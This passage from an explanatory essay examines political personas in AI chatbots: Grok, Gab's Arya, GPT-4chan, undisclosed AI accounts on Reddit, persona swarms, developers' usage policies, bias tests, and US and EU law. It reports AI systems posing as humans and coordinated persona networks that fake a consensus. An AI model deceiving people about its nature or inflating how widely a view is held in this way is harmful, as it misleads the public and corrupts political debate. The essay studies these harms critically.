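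We can't tell from the reporters' observations which of these explanations is right. If the chatbot had declined half of such questions at random from the beginning, three independent attempts on the first day would still all have been answered one time in eight (0.5³), and the refusals on the second day would then have looked like a new policy. Storage makes the attempts even less informative, because several reporters who ask the same question within two hours may all be reading one answer. But chance alone does not explain why the refusals seem to have started on the second day. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the General Services Administration, a federal agency, did not immediately answer questions about the guardrails.

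This case therefore doesn't establish that anyone gave the chatbot a political viewpoint, and there is no documented harm to users beyond inconsistent information. It does show that people can't see the instructions behind the chatbot's answers, though they may take those answers as the government's own. The next version, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete forms and applications, such as enrolling in Medicare. An unexplained refusal to help with one of these could harm someone more than an answer about an old election.

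### Advertised, altered and concealed

| Case | Who set the viewpoint, and how | What the audience knew | Documented harm | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4chan | Kilcher, by fine-tuning on forum posts | Nothing at first | Mass hostile posting, deception and lasting suspicion | Hugging Face disabled downloads |
| Gab's chatbots | Gab, at least partly by instructions | The general lean, but not the instructions | Holocaust denial and other falsehoods | Gab defended them and expanded to X |
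| Grok | xAI, by changing instructions and perhaps by training | That Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot, but not each change as it happened | Antisemitic posts in public replies | xAI paused replies, apologised and published a new prompt |
| Zurich accounts | Researchers, by prompts with invented identities | Nothing | Deception without consent | A warning, account bans and no publication |
| America.gov | No one is known to have set one | That it was a government service | Inconsistent answers | Some answers returned the same day |

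Gab advertised the viewpoint of its chatbot, Arya, which gave people a fair chance to avoid it. People on X had less protection because Arya's replies reached some who had not chosen it and may never have heard of Gab. The advertisement was also vague. A label like "conservative principles" can correctly describe a chatbot's political leaning but mislead people about how extreme it is, because most conservatives would not expect the phrase to cover Holocaust denial.

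What Grok's users had learned about it, by contrast, could become wrong overnight. xAI has been more open about its prompts than Gab, which helped outsiders spot the changes of early July. But the company said the worst posts came from old instructions that had been restored by mistake, and someone who read the public prompt that morning would presumably not have known about them. Publishing a prompt therefore protects people only if the published version is complete and matches the one in use.

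Members of r/changemyview believed they were talking to a person, so they couldn't discount a slant or decide to leave. Their main protection was the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, which the Zurich researchers broke. The researchers' AI comments were milder than the outputs of Grok or the Hitler character, so the most offensive persona is not necessarily the most deceptive. A toxicity audit of the Zurich comments would probably have found little wrong.

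The fastest remedies came where one company controlled the service. xAI could stop Grok's replies within a day, but Hugging Face could only stop new downloads of GPT-4chan. Publicity helped whenever someone backed down, though Torba treated the same kind of publicity as advertising.

### Many personas at once

Someone who runs hundreds of AI accounts can make an opinion look common. Suppose a reader treats each comment from an apparently independent person as weak evidence for a claim, multiplying the odds that it is true by 1.5. Ten such comments would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If one operator wrote all ten, the reader should count them as one comment at most. Labeling each account's politics wouldn't correct this error, because the labels wouldn't show that one person runs all the accounts.

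In 2024, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University identified a network of 686 accounts on X that used language models to support Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times that year. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. The operators used Claude to write some of the content and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share a post, based on that persona's politics. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

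Both campaigns produced text cheaply, but neither report established that they changed votes or opinions. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and their colleagues, warns of much more capable personas that could remember their past conversations, coordinate with one another, adapt to people's reactions in real time and create a false impression of consensus. Each of these abilities is plausible for current agents, which can already work in large teams. But the article does not document a campaign that combined them all and swung public opinion.

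One reason for doubt is that accounts need an audience. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, makes this point about AI persuasion in general in MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*. His research found that, in a controlled conversation, AI can shift attitudes more than traditional advertisements do, but he says that deciding an election would require solving "the delivery problem", which nobody has done. A new account with no followers may write excellent arguments that almost nobody reads. Arya averaged only about 160 views per reply on X, even though users had asked for its answers.

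Personas reach readers more easily in a small community. Kilcher's 15,000 posts in a day made up more than a tenth of his board's traffic but would have gone almost unnoticed on X. On r/changemyview, people who post an opinion are expected to engage with the replies, so the Zurich accounts had attentive readers from the start. A campaign aimed at a town's local forum before a vote on a new road might need only a dozen personas. The harm would also be local, so national monitoring could easily miss it.

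The record also omits any campaigns that nobody caught. Reddit detected many of the Zurich accounts, but others kept posting for months, and the researchers reported in their draft that no forum member had raised concerns that AI might be writing the comments. The moderators found out because the researchers told them. An operator with a political aim would have no reason to do that, so the small reach of the known campaigns is only weak evidence about the reach of undetected ones.

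## Who should get access to such a model, and what do the rules require?

Haller and colleagues put a demo of OpinionGPT on the web but did not release the model. They feared that people could use it to polarise debates, spread harmful ideologies or manipulate public opinion. They planned to give selected researchers access through a protected API, which would let them query the model without getting its weights.

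They also published most of what someone would need to build a copy: the base model, the forums, the filters, the training settings and the exact prompt format.

### Four forms of access

| Form of access | What an abuser can do | What an outside auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web demo | Copy single answers and remove the labels | Answers to a modest number of questions |
| Controlled interface | Generate text in bulk until the operator closes the account | Large comparisons with fixed settings, within the operator's terms |
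| Open weights | Generate without limit, retrain the model and pass it on | Weights, activations and exact repeats of earlier tests |
| Data and recipe | Train a copy or a more extreme version | The training answers and how the makers selected them |

A demo limits how much text an abuser can get, but not what they do with it. Someone collecting one answer a minute by hand would need 250 hours to match the roughly 15,000 posts that GPT-4chan made in a day. The same limit slows auditors. To compare how a persona and a baseline write about two religious groups, with 770 texts for each combination, an auditor needs 3,080 texts, which would take about 51 hours at the same rate.

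With a controlled interface, the operator can give auditors accounts and refuse propagandists, but it also decides what the auditors may test. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow evaluation and benchmarking but forbid "unsolicited safety testing". The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the company now behind Grok, forbids adversarial prompting and requires the company's written consent to bypass safeguards. Someone who wants to test how easily a persona turns hateful may therefore need permission from the company they are auditing.

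Open weights remove that dependence, and some questions can't be answered without them. Bućan and colleagues could not tell whether training was the reason their most extreme personas stopped shifting the models further, and they note that finding out would require access to the weights. But nobody can recall open weights after release, as Hugging Face found with GPT-4chan.

Publishing the data would let an auditor check, for example, whether OpinionGPT's reliance on upvoted replies removed minority views, but it would not prove that the model behind the demo was trained on that data.

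### What withholding one model achieves

Everything needed to build a substitute was already public when Haller and colleagues made their decision. Anyone could download Llama 2 and the same archive of Reddit's 20,000 most popular forums, then train adapters. Producing a substitute has since become much easier. A few dozen examples and less than $10 were enough to push GPT-3.5 politically left or right, and a paragraph in a system prompt now greatly shifts commercial models' results on a political questionnaire. A propagandist would get better text by prompting almost any current model than by using OpinionGPT.

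The best reply is that most potential abusers would not go to the trouble of training their own model. In a hypothetical case where 20 people would misuse a ready-made model but only 2 of them would train their own, withholding the model prevents 18 cases of misuse, at least until someone else publishes a substitute. Withholding it also lets the makers correct the model or shut it down later.

This reply is stronger when people can't easily get the same output elsewhere. It is persuasive for GPT-4chan, which readily wrote hateful posts that a commercial chatbot would usually refuse to write. It is weak for OpinionGPT, because most chatbots will imitate a liberal or a conservative on request. Withholding OpinionGPT's weights was reasonable in 2023, when less was known about how such models would be used, but keeping them from auditors now probably does more harm than good.

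### What developers let operators and users do

Most people who set a persona use a company's model, so that company's terms affect them more than a university's release decision does. The usage rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI do not specifically forbid a newspaper, for example, from offering a chatbot labelled "conservative".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
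| Labelled political persona | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| AI posing as a human to deceive | Banned as deceit or impersonation | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Openly labelled campaign messages | Banned at scale | Allowed, with limits on deception and targeting | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Decisions on jobs, credit or housing | Need human review | Need review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Need human supervision if they could harm someone's rights | Banned if automated |

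OpenAI explicitly lets operators change a model's viewpoint. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level default in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, so operators and users can override it. They cannot switch on targeted manipulation of political views. To illustrate the difference, OpenAI says a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult them for fun, but cannot get help making a bomb by asking for it.

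The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives competition as a reason to trust operators, since those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That argument works poorly for a hidden slant, because people can't leave a service over something they haven't noticed, and OpenAI accepts in the same document that users may not know about an operator's instructions. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour but only encourages operators to do the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits. The listed changes do not mention political viewpoints.

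OpenAI is much stricter about campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale that support or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure, directly or by implication. Nobody may build a public campaign chatbot or write separate messages for different groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out. A candidate may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech they will deliver.

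So the newspaper's chatbot could explain why conservatives favour lower taxes. If it urged thousands of readers to vote Republican, it would probably break the rules, even with its honest label. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt.

Anthropic once had a similar ban on campaign and lobbying content. In 2025 it replaced the ban with narrower limits on uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, because users had complained that the ban also blocked policy research and civic education. In its election tests, Anthropic now counts a request for campaign content as legitimate. In a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Anthropic also tests how Claude responds to people who try to run influence operations with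 fake personas.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on such personas. It forbids using them to mislead people about who wrote something, whether the writer is human, or how widely a view is held. The last rule addresses the harm from one operator running many accounts, which labeling each account would not prevent. The policy's ban on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI but need not name Claude.

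The other two companies say less about politics. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and passing off AI text as purely human work, in each case when the aim is to deceive. SpaceXSI forbids fake accounts and requires transparency about AI use. It also bars operators from presenting SpaceXSI's services as their own, so the newspaper would have to be more open about using Grok than about using Claude.

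All four would prohibit AI accounts like the ones the Zurich researchers ran on Reddit, but none of their usage rules requires an operator to disclose a chatbot's political lean. An operator could arguably comply with all of them while giving a chatbot a hidden conservative persona, as long as the operator told readers they were talking to AI and the chatbot avoided deception and campaigning.

Enforcing these rules also depends on the company noticing a breach. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend accounts, but no company can do that for a model running on someone else's computer.

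### What the developers' own bias tests cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. According to Bućan and colleagues, OpenAI's October test scores answers on five axes: refusals, uneven coverage of the two sides, emotional escalation, dismissing the user's view, and presenting political opinions as the model's own. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative.

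Anthropic's November test compared several companies' models using pairs of requests from opposite political sides. One request might be for an essay supporting the Democratic approach to health care, and the other for an essay supporting the Republican approach. A grading model checked whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether the tested model refused either request.

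Both tests vary what the user asks for, but neither measures how the model's behavior changes when its system prompt gives it a political persona. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how the newspaper's chatbot will behave. Bućan and colleagues recommend that audits report both a model's default position and how far instructions can shift it.

The same tests would need a different pass mark when the model uses a persona. Suppose a grader scores two essays out of 10 for how well they argue their case, one for gun rights and one for gun control. Without a persona, both get 8. With the conservative persona, the gun rights essay gets 9 and the gun control essay gets 5. That 4-point gap would be a fault in a neutral assistant, but it is roughly what someone who chose that persona asked for.

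A political persona is also meant to express opinions and cover one side more fully. Choosing that persona should not change the model's other behavior. A conservative chatbot, for example, should be no more likely than a neutral one to insult a liberal reader, refuse her ordinary questions or invent statistics. An evaluation of selectable bias could report intended and unintended changes separately.

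### The American rules on neutrality

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 sets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", for language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), as director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." A federal employee who asks for the conservative case against a regulation has prompted the slant, so the exception applies. A menu that offers "liberal" and "conservative" voices probably qualifies too, because the user can see the choice. An undisclosed persona in the system prompt does not qualify.

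The exception applies only to neutrality. A persona in a federal service would still have to meet the truth-seeking principle, which requires it to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. For example, it would not be allowed to make a false claim about who won an election, even if the user had chosen the persona.

The rules bind companies through their contracts with agencies and do not regulate what they sell to anyone else. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report biased output. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any fine-tuning or filters that a reseller has added. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of a bias test. Agencies should generally not demand the model's weights.

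If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only "to the extent practicable". The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The rules have a further gap when the government operates the model. A contract can stop a vendor from hiding a slant, but it does little to stop an agency from writing a slanted system prompt for a model it has already bought. The guidance calls for agencies to document models they develop themselves, but it does not clearly require them to publish the instructions they add to another developer's model. Outsiders would have needed those instructions to explain America.gov's changing answers.

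### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to private companies as well as governments, but it has no general requirement of political neutrality. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

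An openly conservative chatbot would rarely meet this test, because a reader who chose it knows what it is for. A hidden persona that persuades lonely pensioners to give away their savings could meet it. It is much less clear whether the test covers a hidden persona that shifts a reader's view of fracking by a few points, because significant harm to that reader is hard to show.

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write published text on matters of public interest must also disclose its use, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The newspaper's chatbot would therefore need an AI notice, but an article that a journalist drafted with it would not if an editor had checked it.

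The Act set August 2026 as the start of these duties. They require disclosure that AI wrote the text, but not of which way the text leans, and experiments have found that disclosing AI authorship does little to make a text less persuasive.

The Act also classes systems intended to influence an election or people's votes as high-risk, so they carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. A party's campaign chatbot could fall into this class even if it states its politics openly. A newspaper's chatbot that only explains conservative views probably would not, because the classification depends on the system's intended use.

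### Discrimination law

Discrimination law covers how an organisation treats people, so it applies mainly to how a persona treats the people it talks to. Suppose a letting agency gives its chatbot the persona of an old-fashioned landlord, and the chatbot then offers fewer viewings to applicants with Turkish names. The agency has the same legal problem as if an employee had done it. Explaining the persona in a notice or letting applicants choose it would not help.

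In the United States, separate federal laws ban discrimination in employment, housing and credit based on traits that include race, religion and sex. EU law bans discrimination by race, ethnic origin or sex in access to goods and services. In both systems, a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can also count as discrimination. An April 2025 executive order directed US federal agencies to give such cases low priority but did not repeal the laws.

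The main American federal laws against discrimination in private employment, housing and credit do not cover political affiliation, so a chatbot that served Republicans worse than Democrats would often be lawful, although some local laws, such as Washington DC's, do protect it. The EU-wide rules against discrimination in services do not cover age, so they would not prohibit an assistant from serving older users worse, though some national laws would.

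Developers' terms fill some of the gaps. Anthropic forbids discrimination based on protected attributes, including caste and disability. It also requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation on, for example, a rental application before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may catch an openly prejudiced refusal, but is less likely to notice that one group's applications come out slightly worse on average, because that only shows when many applications are compared.

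### Who answers for a persona

Bućan and colleagues point out that when an operator writes a persona, a person has chosen its content and others can hold that person responsible for it. Under Anthropic's terms, whoever builds or deploys an agent is responsible for ensuring that it follows the rules, including when it uses a browser or another tool.

Operators may try to pass that responsibility on. Humboldt University of Berlin's *About OpinionGPT* disclaims liability for damages and says the outputs reflect views in the training data, not those of the creators. The researchers can fairly say they don't hold those views, but they chose the forums, kept the most upvoted replies and wrote the labels. A visitor who accepts the conditions may lose a claim against the university, but a person defamed by an answer hasn't agreed to those conditions.

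If the user chooses the persona, responsibility is divided. Someone who selects "conservative" and posts the answer under a false name is responsible for the deception, but they did not decide what "conservative" would mean. If the persona denies the Holocaust, as some of Gab's did, the operator who built and named it is responsible for the mismatch between its name and its answers, and the developer may share the blame if its model should have refused.

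The hardest case is a persona that software infers from past conversations. Bućan and colleagues observe that nobody explicitly wrote such a profile, and that the user it is supposed to represent may be unable to inspect it. In their example of a tutor for children, parents, schools, companies and regulators could all claim the right to set the default. With an inferred profile, the default may change without any of them deciding to change it.

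OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT address this. A user's history can override the lowest level of defaults, called guidelines, without an explicit request, but it should never override anything above that level. If objectivity is still a user-level default, it ranks above the guidelines. A user could then ask ChatGPT to argue as a Republican, but a history of Republican-sounding questions should not make it do so. The election audit found a small shift towards users' own parties, which suggests that practice may not fully match the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

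An operator that builds its own profiles has less freedom. OpenAI forbids customers from using its services to profile people or infer sensitive attributes about them. EU data protection law treats political opinions as a special category of personal data, which a company generally cannot process without explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

It is fairest to hold whoever runs the memory system responsible for an inferred persona, because only they can see how the profile affects the answers. They could show users the profile and let them correct it. A user who reads "probably conservative" and leaves it in place has come closer to choosing that persona than a user who never sees it.
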